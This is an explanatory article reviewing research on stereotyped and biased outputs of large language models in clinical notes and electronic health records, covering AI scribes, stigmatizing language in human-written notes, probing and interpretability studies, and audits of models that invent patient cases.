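# Stereotyped outputs of large language models in clinical documentation and electronic health records

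## How language models entered the medical record, and what a stereotyped output is

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text in response to an input. Hospitals and doctors' practices now use LLMs to draft visit notes, summarise long files, answer patients' messages and advise on diagnosis and treatment. Most of this work draws on or adds to the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file of a patient's notes, results, diagnoses and treatment that clinicians share. Researchers have found that the models' writing and advice sometimes reflect beliefs about a patient's race, gender, illness or social position that the facts of the case do not justify.

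### The clinical note

A typical note has four main parts. The history of present illness retells the patient's account of what is wrong. The examination lists what the clinician saw, heard and measured, and the results section holds laboratory values and scans. In the assessment and plan, the part readers use most, the clinician states what the problem probably is and what to do about it. *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes*, by Chen, Leung and Bajra, traces this layout to a format that the physician Lawrence Weed introduced in 1968 and that software makers later built into the EHR. The paper gives the note four purposes: reminding its author, informing colleagues, serving as a legal and billing record, and explaining care to patients, many of whom can now read their own notes.

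Some parts of the record leave more to the writer's judgment than others. A potassium level is the same whoever types it, but in the patient's history the writer decides which of the patient's statements to keep and whether the patient "reports" pain or "claims" it.

### One visit through an AI scribe

An AI scribe records and transcribes a consultation, then uses a language model to draft the note. For example, a 54-year-old man might come in about a sore knee and mention that he stopped taking his blood pressure tablets because they made him dizzy.

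In NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026), Mara Gordon, a family physician in New Jersey, says she begins such a visit by asking permission, starting an app on her phone and putting the phone on the desk. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the later steps. The phone turns sound into numbers, and each later stage works only from the output of the stage before it. If the man winced when he bent his knee and nobody said so aloud, the later stages have no record of it.

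Speech recognition software then estimates which words best fit the sound. Several sentences may fit when people talk fast, talk over each other, or have an accent that was rare in the training data. The software also labels who spoke, and a wrong label can turn the doctor's question into the patient's statement. Accuracy can already differ between groups at this stage. Kuhn cites a study of home-health visits in which speech recognition transcribed Black patients' speech less accurately than White patients' speech, although that study did not test a complete scribe.

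The language model receives the transcript and instructions about the note's format. It drafts the note by repeatedly predicting likely continuations, so patterns in its training text affect the wording. The man said, in effect, "I stopped them, they made me dizzy." Real notes contain at least two clinical phrases that loosely fit this remark. One is "stopped medication because of dizziness". The other is "noncompliant with medication", which omits his reason and is stigmatizing language, meaning wording that casts doubt on, blames or belittles the patient.

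The draft then goes back to the clinician, who is supposed to review, edit and sign it. Gordon reports catching drafts with the wrong gender or age. Signing makes the clinician responsible for the text and adds it to the permanent record. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out that clinicians share and reuse this text and copy it into later notes. Eileen Kim, a specialist in clinical informatics at the University of California San Diego, told NPR that an overburdened doctor may sign a faulty note, and another AI tool may then read the chart and spread the error. A year later, a summary of the 54-year-old's file might open with "history of noncompliance" and omit the dizziness.

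### Other uses, and how common they are

Scribes are the most visible use. Some also write referrals, discharge letters and letters to patients, according to *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation in England. Separate tools condense years of notes into a page for the next nurse or doctor, or draft replies to messages patients send through a hospital's website. Clinical decision support software gives clinicians a recommendation about a particular patient, such as a diagnosis, urgency level or treatment. Models can also produce synthetic records, which describe invented patients. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of three Chinese models, treats writing teaching cases for medical students as a common application.

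Two American surveys show how far these tools have spread. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed responses from 2,203 hospitals, collected between April and October 2025. It found that 77% used generative AI, which produces new text, up from 32% in 2024. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed physicians in January and February 2026. Its headline figure for AI use is 81%, but this includes the 9% of physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers; 72% named at least one use.

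| Use | Hospitals (Richwine and colleagues) | Physicians (American Medical Association) |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting visit notes | 73% | 28% (includes charts and billing codes) |
| Summarising charts | 33% for nursing handoff, 26% for transfers of care | 28% |
| Discharge documents | 34% | 30% (includes care plans and progress notes) |
| Replies to patients' messages | 42% | 19% |
| Decision support | 54% (includes older predictive software) | 17% (help with diagnosis) |

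The columns differ so much partly because a hospital can answer yes when only some of its doctors use a tool. Even doctors who have a scribe often leave it off. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that 32% of more than 1,800 users at five hospitals turned the scribe on in more than half of their visits. In a randomized trial of two products, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), physicians used them in about a third of visits. Reported use is higher at the Cleveland Clinic. In *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, Merlino, Blue and colleagues (2026) count over 4,800 clinicians and 3.5 million encounters, with established users running the scribe in 70% of eligible encounters. The clinic wrote that account with the scribe's vendor.

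Adoption also varies by hospital ownership. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports adjusted adoption rates of 70% for nonprofit hospitals and 29% for for-profit hospitals among those that use Epic, the largest American EHR vendor.

Estimates of how many British general practitioners use AI scribes conflict. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, found that 40% of 598 general practitioners were using one, on average in 60% of consultations. *Ambient AI in primary care* found that 14% of 1,003 were doing so in August 2025. Both were online surveys, which may attract people interested in the subject, so the true share is uncertain. Derksen and colleagues also found that, of the current users who described what they did with their scribe, 9% used it to help with clinical decisions such as refining a diagnosis,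 which goes beyond its intended purpose.

### Three forms of stereotyped output

A stereotyped output is model text or advice that treats a patient according to beliefs about a group rather than the facts of the case. It can take three forms, and a model may show one without the others.

A model can associate a disease too strongly with one group. Suppose a lecturer asks for ten practice cases of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common among Black Americans than among White Americans, and the model makes all ten patients Black women. Each case is plausible, but a student who learns from the set will be slower to think of sarcoidosis in a White man with the same symptoms. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured this tendency by having two models invent 36,000 patients. For each disease, they subtracted a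 group's real share of patients from its share of the invented patients, and called the difference misrepresentation. For Black patients, OpenAI's o3-mini had a median misrepresentation of 44 percentage points across 18 conditions.

A model can also describe the same facts differently for different groups of patients. Two emergency records might differ only in the patient's sex, with both patients rating their abdominal pain at eight out of ten. A model might summarize the man's record as "severe abdominal pain, 8/10" and the woman's as "anxious, complaining of abdominal pain". The change of wording is linguistic bias, a difference in the words used for the same facts. The missing pain score is inclusion bias, a difference in which facts a summary includes. Models could have learned these patterns from text written by people. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, for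 example, found higher odds of stigmatizing language in the notes of Black patients.

A model can also recommend different care for similar patients. For example, if a White patient and a Black patient have the same kidney stone, pain and medical history, the model might recommend a strong painkiller for the White patient but a weaker one and a drug test for the Black patient. Each recommendation may look plausible by itself, and a clinician who sees only one of the patients has nothing to compare it with.

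### Two kinds of harm

Researchers who study bias in language technology distinguish representational harm, being described unfairly, from allocational harm, which in medicine means being given less or different care. The "anxious" summary is an example of the first, and the weaker painkiller is an example of the second. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software and found that about one in six mixed the two kinds of harm. Many of these assumed that stereotypes would lead to worse treatment, without measuring whether they did. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

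That assumption needs evidence in medicine too. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) describes representational harm as often "upstream" of allocational harm. A medical record can link the two unusually directly, because the next clinician or model to use it bases decisions about care partly on what the note contains. But an experiment that finds biased wording or advice has not shown that a clinician acted on it or that a patient received worse treatment.

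Blodgett and colleagues also argue that representational harm matters in itself, because language helps maintain social hierarchies. A patient who finds in her record that her pain was attributed to anxiety has reason to complain even if her next prescription doesn't change.

### When a difference is justified

A good model should still consider who the patient is. A doctor seeing a thirty-year-old woman with abdominal pain should consider pregnancy, and a model that treated her exactly like a man would be dangerous. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that the field has largely missed this point. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. They propose giving a model two scores, one for whether it distinguishes between groups when it should and one for whether it avoids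 doing so when it shouldn't. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) also warns that forcing identical treatment can produce serious factual errors.

Race is the hard case because medicine has often used it as a stand-in for something else. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) gives many examples. American rheumatologists recommended that Southeast Asian and African American patients have a genetic test before taking the gout drug allopurinol, because a gene variant linked to a sometimes fatal skin reaction is more common in those groups. But the variant's frequency also varies a good deal within populations, even within Switzerland, so race is a poor guide to who carries it. About two in three Americans of African ancestry have a blood trait, the Duffy null phenotype, that can lower their count of one type of white blood cell without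 raising their risk of infection. A clinician who does not know this may order needless tests or withhold chemotherapy. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, tend to read too high in people with darker skin, so the relevant fact is pigmentation.

These cases suggest asking what fact the group label stands in for, and whether the difference in treatment would still be justified if the clinician knew that fact. For allopurinol, a gene test gives the answer whatever the patient's race. When the direct fact is missing, a group's measured risk can be a reason to check for something, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold care. The National Academies say that nobody should rely on race or ethnicity as a causal explanation for an individual's health, although recording them remains necessary for finding inequities.

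Removing race from a clinical equation may harm some patients as well as help others. From 1999, standard equations for kidney function included a term for race because studies had found higher blood levels of creatinine, a waste product, in Black participants. Critics objected that the equations overestimated Black patients' kidney function and could delay transplants. A task force then recommended an equation without race and wider use of a blood marker that does not vary by race. The change should put more Black patients on transplant lists, but the National Academies note that it may also reduce some patients' access to chemotherapy and clinical trials.

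The test applies differently to the three forms of stereotyped output. When a model invents patients, some link between disease and group is correct, and the error is exaggerating it. The standard for comparison is also a choice, because a lecturer might reasonably prefer a varied set of cases to one that mirrors national statistics. When a model gives advice, the result depends on whether the group label adds medical information that the case does not already contain. The test is easiest to apply to wording, because no fact about a group makes "claims" a better verb than "reports" for one patient's pain.

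Many researchers therefore write vignettes, short patient cases in which the clinical facts should determine the answer. They make two versions of each case, called a counterfactual pair, that differ in only one detail, such as race or gender. To answer different questions, other researchers count words in real notes or observe what happens in clinics.

| What researchers do | Question the design can answer |
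|---|---|
| Count words in human-written notes, by patient group | Do the notes that models learn from and read already describe groups differently? |
| Ask a model to invent many patients with a disease | Which groups does the model tie to which diseases, and how far does it exceed real rates? |
| Change the patient's identity and compare the summaries | Does the model keep different facts, or choose different words, for the same case? |
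| Change the patient's identity and compare the decisions | Does the advice change, and in what share of pairs? |
| Change the wording of the note and keep the facts | Does stigmatizing language in a record alter what a model produces from it? |
| Observe AI scribes in working clinics | What do the tools write about real patients, and what do clinicians correct? |
| Show clinicians biased output and record their decisions | Do clinicians notice the bias, or follow it? |

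## Studies of human-written notes and of the models trained on them

Developers may train a language model on clinicians' notes, and the writers' habits then affect which words the model is likely to produce. Hospitals also use models to process existing notes, for example to summarize a long file for a nurse, regardless of what the models learned in training. In both cases, it matters how often clinicians write stigmatizing language, and about whom.

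### How often clinicians write it

Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, examined 40,113 notes about 18,459 patients at a Chicago medical center, most of them from 2020. All were "history and physical" notes, which cover a patient's history, examination and treatment plan and which colleagues often draw on for their own notes. The team chose 15 descriptors with help from an expert panel, including "noncompliant", "agitated" and "refused". A simple word search would also have picked up sentences that don't describe patients negatively, such as those about the "non-compliant" balloons surgeons use or patients who are "calm and cooperative". The team therefore labelled 6,818 sentences by hand as negative, positive or out of context, and trained software on two-thirds of them to sort the rest.

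The software found at least one negative descriptor in the notes of 8.2% of patients. After adjusting for age, sex, insurance, illness and several other factors, Sun and colleagues estimated that Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of White patients of having a descriptor in their notes (95% confidence interval 1.99 to 3.24). Odds are the number of patients with a descriptor divided by the number without one, so this does not quite mean "2.54 times as likely". Before adjustment, 11.3% of Black patients and 3.9% of White patients had a descriptor. At percentages this low, the odds ratio is similar to the ratio of the percentages, but when the wording is common, it makes the gap look larger.

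A much larger study looked only at whether clinicians believed their patients. Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, searched 13 million notes about 1.5 million patients in a mid-Atlantic health system. They counted words such as "claims" and "insists", terms such as "malingering", and remarks that the patient was a poor "historian", meaning that the patient described their own illness poorly. Their software took context into account, so it counted "He insists he has stopped drinking" as doubt, but not a patient's insistence on seeing a cardiologist.

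Language casting doubt on patients' credibility appeared in 0.82% of the notes. The rate was about 1.1% for Black patients and 0.7% for White patients, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.29. The gap was wider for remarks about patients' ability to recount their medical history (odds ratio 1.50) than for remarks about their honesty (1.16). Notes on Hispanic patients showed no overall difference from those on White patients, and notes on Asian patients expressed less doubt.

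In an exception to the pattern, clinicians were less likely to write "drug-seeking" or "narcotic-seeking" about Black patients than about others. Beach and colleagues suspect that clinicians know this stereotype and avoid the words. If they are right, a test that looks only for the most notorious phrases could underestimate bias in a hospital's notes or a model's output.

The share of notes that contain stigmatizing language depends heavily on what researchers count. Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, found language of doubt in most of 54,936 hospital admission notes, whereas Beach and colleagues had found it in fewer than 1% of notes. Lee and colleagues point out that doctors have written "denies" and "complains" for nearly 200 years and may not consider the words disparaging. Even so, language of doubt was more common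 in notes on Black patients.

*Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* also used a broad definition. It analysed 206,248 notes on 18,646 patients who gave birth at two hospitals in the northeastern United States between 2017 and 2019, and found stigmatizing language for 49.3% of the patients. Its examples include "Unsure if patient telling the truth", which few people would defend, but also "Complained of itching on palms/soles" and a note that staff "received" a patient awake and alert. Many clinicians would see nothing wrong with the last two, so the 49.3% figure reflects the study's choice of categories as much as how staff wrote about patients.

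In the birth notes, the share was 54.9% for Black patients and 46.7% for White patients. The odds ratio was 1.39 before adjustment, 1.22 after adjusting for demographic factors and 1.16 after also adjusting for the circumstances of the birth. Black patients also had higher odds of having positive language in their notes, such as wording that presents a choice as the patient's own. The hospitals had no record of race for 45% of patients, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. This probably put some patients in the wrong group, which would tend to make a real difference look smaller.

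| Study | Records | What counted | How common | Adjusted odds ratio, Black against White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 40,113 notes, Chicago | 15 negative descriptors | 8.2% of patients | 2.54 |
| Beach and colleagues | 13.1 million notes, mid-Atlantic states | Explicit doubt about honesty or competence | 0.82% of notes | 1.29 |
| *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* | 206,248 notes, northeastern US | Four broad categories | 49.3% of patients | 1.16 |

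### Race, illness and circumstances

Beach and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.55 before adjustment and 1.29 after adjusting for insurance, substance use disorder, severe mental illness and other factors. The lower figure is fairer if patients with these conditions really do refuse treatment more often. But discrimination may also affect who ends up on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, or who is diagnosed with substance use disorder. In that case, adjustment removes part of the bias that the researchers want to measure. Sun and colleagues published both unadjusted and adjusted results for this reason.

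These studies also cannot check a note against what happened between doctor and patient. A patient who turned down a scan and a patient whose doctor never explained it may both appear as "refused". Sun and colleagues add that patients may miss treatment because of its cost or because they distrust doctors, and calling them "noncompliant" then blames them for something outside their control.

This language is more strongly associated with some illnesses than with race. Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease*, returned to the Chicago records and counted seven of the original descriptors. Sickle cell disease is an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain, often treated with opioids, and 99% of the sickle cell patients in this sample were Black. Negative descriptors appeared in 15% of notes on patients with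 sickle cell disease and 14% of notes on those with opioid use disorder, compared with 7% for Black patients without sickle cell disease and 3% for patients who were not Black and had none of the conditions studied. Clinicians may be treating patients who need opioids for pain as if they were addicted, although most of the sickle cell patients had no diagnosis of opioid use disorder.

Notes from New York's public hospitals do not follow the usual racial pattern. Gogia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net*, searched 15 million notes for terms such as "combative", "belligerent" and "difficult patient". At least one term appeared in the notes of 4.7% of White patients, 4.1% of Black patients and 2.1% of Hispanic patients, and the odds remained higher for White patients than for Black patients after adjustment. The shares were higher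 for patients who had been homeless (15.9%) and for those with an alcohol or drug disorder (15.3%). The search left out "noncompliant" and "refused", two of the most common descriptors in the Chicago study, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. They suggest that a hospital cannot assume its own notes follow the pattern found elsewhere.

Researchers have studied gender identity much less. *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* (Xue, Chayko and Singh, 2026) compares 366 notes on gender-expansive patients (those who are transgender, nonbinary or otherwise outside the usual two categories) with 388 notes on other patients. The notes come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymized records from a Boston hospital. The researchers searched for terms such as "transgender" and reviewed the candidate notes by hand. They labelled 62.3% of the notes on gender-expansive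 patients as stigmatizing, compared with 25.5% of the others, an adjusted odds ratio of 4.87.

Much of the difference was misgendering, such as calling a transgender woman "he", which appeared in 152 of the 366 notes. When the researchers excluded misgendering, the share fell to 41.8% and the odds ratio to 2.12. These lower figures also call for caution. The keyword search found patients whose gender identity a clinician chose to mention, and they may differ from those whose clinicians did not mention it. Xue and colleagues also adjusted for race, age and language but not for psychiatric illness, and their category of descriptors includes "agitated", which in some of these notes may accurately describe a person in crisis.

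### How copying spreads a phrase

Suppose the man with the sore knee, who stopped his blood pressure tablets because they made him dizzy, goes into hospital a year later with chest pain. The admitting doctor types "noncompliant with medication". The next morning a colleague writes her progress note by copying that text and updating it. By the fourth day the phrase is in four notes. It then goes into the discharge summary, which his family doctor pastes into the clinic record. Several clinicians now appear to have judged him noncompliant, although only the admitting doctor did.

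Duplicated text is common in clinical notes. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed 104 million notes from a Pennsylvania health system. They counted a word as duplicated if it was part of any ten-word sequence that had already appeared in that patient's record. Half of the text (50.1%) was duplicated, and 45.9% of the duplicated text came from a different author. In four common types of note, the duplicated share rose from 33% in 2015 to 54% in 2020. The method misses paraphrases, so actual repetition is probably higher.

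Steinkamp and colleagues attribute copied text in clinical notes to the design of the software rather than to careless doctors. The software requires a new document at every encounter, and clinicians copy old but important facts forward to keep them in view. Copying also spreads errors until nobody can correct every copy.

These figures describe text in general. None of these studies followed a stigmatizing phrase from its first appearance through later notes, and Sun and colleagues say that their data cannot show whether one descriptor leads to others. But clinicians probably copy words like "noncompliant" along with the rest of a note. Unless developers remove duplicates, a copied remark also appears several times in a language model's training text and in any patient file the model summarizes.

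### What a fill-in-the-blank probe measures

Researchers can test what a model has learned by having it fill in a missing word in a sentence. In an early medical example, *Hurtful Words* (2020), Zhang, Lu and colleagues gave the model SciBERT a sentence about a patient who became violent and was "sent to" a place left blank. The model filled in a hospital when the sentence called the patient white and prison when it called the patient Black.

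Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, applied the same idea to ClinicalBERT, a small language model whose developers trained it on notes from the Boston hospital behind the MIMIC databases. ClinicalBERT predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. The probe has five steps:

1. Take a sentence of the kind found in the records, such as "Staff noted that the patient appeared agitated throughout the morning shift."
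2. Replace "agitated" with a blank and put "white male" before "patient". Record the probability that the model gives to "agitated" as the missing word.
3. Change only the description, to "black male", "asian female" and so on, and record the probability again.
4. Subtract the logarithm of the "white male" probability from the logarithm of the new one. If "agitated" has a probability of 2% for the white man and 1% for the Black man, the score is log(0.01) − log(0.02), or about −0.69. A negative score means that the word became less likely.
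5. Repeat this with many sentences, and test whether the scores differ from zero by more than chance would explain.

Soetan used 98 sentences and eight combinations of race and gender. For some words, such as "requested", the audit compared raw probabilities rather than log probabilities. It then checked whether words to which the model gave a higher probability for one group were also more common in that group's notes.

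The model's word probabilities sometimes differed from the patterns in its training data. "Refused" was about twice as frequent in notes on Black patients as in notes on White patients (15.4 versus 7.8 per 10,000 words), yet the model gave the word a lower probability for Black women than for White men. It also gave "agitated" a lower probability for Black patients of both sexes. "Requested", "agreed" and "declined", which all show a patient making a choice, were also less likely for Black patients.

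Soetan reports that 65.6% of the significant results contradict the notes, and concludes that the model mostly amplifies bias rather than inheriting it. That conclusion goes too far, because if "refused" appears more often in notes about Black patients but the model predicts it less often for them, the model has reversed the pattern. The suppression of "requested" and "agreed" is a more plausible sign of harm, because it makes Black patients seem less involved in decisions.

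The percentage is based on 32 significant results, but the paper's tables list only 17. The comparison sample of notes also looks very small. Every word rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000, which is what a sample of about 2,100 words would produce. In a sample of that size, a single occurrence of "requested" would have reversed the comparison with White patients for that word. The audit demonstrates the method clearly but is weak evidence about where the model's associations came from.

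### Guessing gender from a social history

In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) directly asked nine models to guess patients' gender, using 958 social histories from a French hospital. A social history is the part of a note that covers work, family, housing, smoking and drinking, which researchers call social determinants of health. Because French marks gender in many nouns, the team first turned each history into a list of neutral entries and gave every occupation in both its masculine and feminine forms. The models answered on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 for "uncertain".

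All nine models can run on a hospital's own computers, and none of the general-purpose ones is newer than early 2025. The researchers measured how far each model's answers were from 4 on average, giving extra weight to confident guesses. Scores can be as large as 3, with a plus or minus sign to show the overall direction. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored 2.25 towards male, and the larger Llama-3.3-70B scored 1.65. Three models adapted for medicine scored slightly higher than the general-purpose models they are based on.

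Occupation had the strongest influence. Most models linked manual work with men, and office work, service work and homemaking with women. Several models also linked smoking, drinking and retirement with men, and being a student with women.

Ngo and colleagues gave 100 of the same cases to nine college-aged people at a French university. Five relied on stereotypes and four mostly stayed near "uncertain". Those five made many of the same links as the models and, if anything, linked manual work with men slightly more strongly. The researchers present this as a trial of the method, since nine students do not represent the public, let alone doctors.

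This may not all be stereotyping. More men than women in France do manual work, so someone told to guess a builder's gender would be sensible to say "male". The score measures how far a model moves from "uncertain", and a model that used accurate statistics would move too. The models were also instructed only to guess, and it would be more worrying if they guessed unprompted. In an example from Ngo and colleagues, a model listed a menstrual problem among the possible diagnoses despite having information that the patient was male.

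### Race without the word

The French experiment is also relevant to masking, the removal of race, gender or other identity words from a text before a model reads it. Masking is meant to reduce biased output, but it works only if the rest of the text does not reveal the identity. Most of the nine models guessed a gender from an occupation and a smoking habit.

In *Write It Like You See It* (2022), Adam, Yang and colleagues removed explicit mentions of race from clinical notes and found that trained models could still predict patients' self-reported race. Human experts could not predict it accurately from the same notes. In a simulation, the researchers also showed that models trained on redacted notes could still reproduce existing bias in treatment decisions.

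A model can infer race from a hospital's masked notes even when a doctor who checks a sample finds nothing that reveals it. The model can combine many faint clues, perhaps including diagnoses, place names and the sort of wording that Sun and Beach counted. Deleting enough of these clues to hide race would also remove facts that the next clinician needs.

### Finding race and gender inside a model

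Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model, whereas probes and guessing games examine it from outside. Each layer of a model turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Researchers can use a technique called patching to find out where gender is stored. They run the model on a text about a woman, save the activations at one layer, and insert them while the model processes a text about a man. If the model then writes about a woman, that layer carried the information about gender.

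In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues used activation patching and found that information about gender was concentrated in the model's middle layers. Patching this information could change the gender of patients in vignettes the model wrote and some of its clinical predictions, such as a patient's risk of depression. Information about race was more spread out and harder to control.

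Ahsan and Wallace followed this with *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (2025). A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that breaks a model's activations into components, some of which correspond to recognizable ideas. In Google's Gemma 2 models, the researchers found a component that responded to phrases such as "African American" but also to words such as "incarceration". When they strengthened it, the model judged a patient more likely to become belligerent.

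This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed one component inside the model and saw its answers change. The result also suggested that weakening the component could reduce the bias. Doing so helped in simple tests but did much less in realistic clinical tasks.

### From an association to an output

Even an accurately measured association in a model may never affect a patient's chart. ClinicalBERT is not used to draft visit notes, and the models that are used for this go through further training and follow detailed instructions. Manually strengthening a component of a model shows what effects it can have, but not how much it affects the output when a doctor uses the model normally.

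Ngo and colleagues found that models' answers depended heavily on the instructions. When told to guess gender but ignore the text's gendered grammar, a Qwen model answered "uncertain" every time and a Llama model mostly refused. The associations were presumably still in the models, since the researchers had changed only the prompt. They acknowledge that other researchers doubt whether such probes predict how a model behaves in real medical work, but argue that probes built from patient records are still a useful supplement to other tests.

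Some associations have plainly reached the output. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked four chatbots nine questions, including some about kidney function and lung capacity. Every chatbot repeated discredited claims about racial differences in at least some of its answers. All four chatbots are now long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but unlike a probe, the study examined what the models wrote.

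A probe that found no bias in a model would not rule out stereotyped summaries either. The model might not associate race with the word "noncompliant", but in a hospital like the one in Chicago, such words would still appear more often in the files of Black patients, and an accurate summary of those files could repeat them.

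## Audits that ask a model to invent patients

Researchers can find out which groups a model links to which diseases by naming only a disease, asking the model to invent patients who have it, and counting how many belong to each group. Lecturers make similar requests when they need teaching cases, as do developers who need synthetic records they can share without exposing anyone's file.

### How the audit works

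The audit has four steps:

1. Choose a disease, such as HIV, and write a request for a patient case that mentions no race or gender.
2. Send the request many times, in several wordings, so that the result does not depend on one phrase.
3. Extract the race and gender of each invented patient and work out each group's share.
4. Subtract the group's share among real patients with the disease, taken from epidemiological studies.

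The result is the group's misrepresentation:

misrepresentation = share of invented patients − share of real patients

Docking and colleagues illustrate the misrepresentation score with HIV. If 60% of the invented patients are Black, compared with 40% of real American patients, the score is 60 − 40 = +20 percentage points. A negative score means that the model invents too few patients from a group.

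For any one disease, the scores of all the groups add up to zero, so a model that invents too many Black patients must invent too few from at least one other group. A group's shortfall also cannot be larger than its real share of patients. If Asian patients make up 5% of the people with a disease and the model never invents one, their score is only −5, which looks minor even though the model has left them out entirely.

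### GPT-4 and the reasoning models

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) developed this audit for OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, which also includes separate experiments on diagnosis and treatment. They found that the model consistently stereotyped the patients it invented. When asked for a case of sarcoidosis, it described a Black patient 97% of the time and a Black woman 81% of the time (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2024).

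Docking and colleagues repeated the audit on OpenAI's o3-mini and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers wrote ten versions of the request, all specifying an American population, and ran each 100 times for each of 18 conditions, producing 18,000 patients per model. The table gives the median misrepresentation across the 18 conditions, in percentage points, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

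| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
| Women | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

For GPT-4, the median for Black patients had been +15. Asian patients make up a small share of American patients with most diseases, so even a small median gap can be large relative to their real share. o3-mini did not overrepresent Asian patients in any condition, and in one it fell 37 points short, which is possible only if they make up at least 37% of real patients with that condition.

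Docking and colleagues treated a gap of more than 20 points as large enough to matter in practice. By that standard, o3-mini misrepresented at least one racial group in 14 of the 18 conditions and DeepSeek-R1 in 16, compared with 12 for GPT-4. For gender, the counts were 10 for o3-mini and 12 for both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4. Any cut-off is partly arbitrary, but cut-offs of 10 and 30 points led to the same conclusion. Statistical significance is a much weaker standard here because, with 1,000 invented patients per condition, a gap of about five points can be enough for p < 0.001. Both o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 differed significantly from the real racial mix in all 18 conditions.

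The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier publication, not from a new run with the same prompts. The newer models' prompts named the United States, which should, if anything, have helped them match American statistics. The reasoning models were therefore probably no better than GPT-4, but the evidence that they were worse is weaker.

The researchers also read the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before producing 20 randomly chosen cases. The model linked the disease to particular groups, in phrases such as "more prevalent in", and picked a patient to match without citing any figures. Docking and colleagues suggest that reasoning may amplify stereotypes by stating them explicitly each time. This is only a guess, because it rests on 20 cases from one model, and a model's written reasoning is not always a faithful account of how it reached its answer.

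### Synthetic records from seven open models

In 2025, researchers ran a similar audit on seven models from the Llama 2, Qwen and Yi families, whose weights anyone can download. Each model wrote 1,000 synthetic records for each of 20 diseases, 140,000 in all. The researchers wanted to know whether larger models, which usually write better records, are also fairer.

The models exaggerated most differences between men and women. Women make up about 89% of American lupus patients, but 98% of the lupus patients invented by the largest Qwen model. Men make up 52% of patients with high blood pressure, but 97% of those the same model invented. Huntington disease affects men and women equally, yet 62% to 91% of the Huntington patients invented by each of the seven models were men.

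The pattern for race was less regular. In the largest Yi model's output, 96% of HIV patients were Black, compared with a real share of 42%. Most models generated too many White patients for colon cancer and bacterial pneumonia. Hispanic patients were underrepresented by an average of 12 percentage points across the seven models.

The researchers concluded that larger models write more complete records but show more bias. The evidence for more bias is thin, and the researchers acknowledge that the trend for gender was not statistically significant. The smallest model, Qwen-1.8B, stated both race and gender in only 63% of its records, and its more even mix of patients was not always more accurate. For example, 48% of its HIV patients were men, when the real figure is 81%. A model may look balanced only because it knows little about who gets a disease. All seven models are also long out of date.

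### Is the model just describing a typical patient?

A doctor asked for one example of a disease will probably describe a typical patient, and nobody would call that bias. Docking and colleagues raise the possibility that a model asked to invent a patient may be doing the same thing, which could undermine the whole method.

Suppose that 45% of people with a disease belong to group A, 35% to group B and 20% to group C, and that a model has learned these figures exactly. If an auditor asks it to invent a patient 1,000 times and it always produces the most common kind, all 1,000 patients will belong to group A. They will overrepresent A by 55 percentage points and underrepresent B by 35 and C by 20. The auditor would record severe bias even though the model had learned the correct proportions.

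Much of the evidence on gender fits this explanation. Docking and colleagues found that both models consistently exaggerated the share of whichever gender is more common among real patients. For high blood pressure, the largest Qwen model scored +45 for men, close to the +48 that a model would score if it always chose a man.

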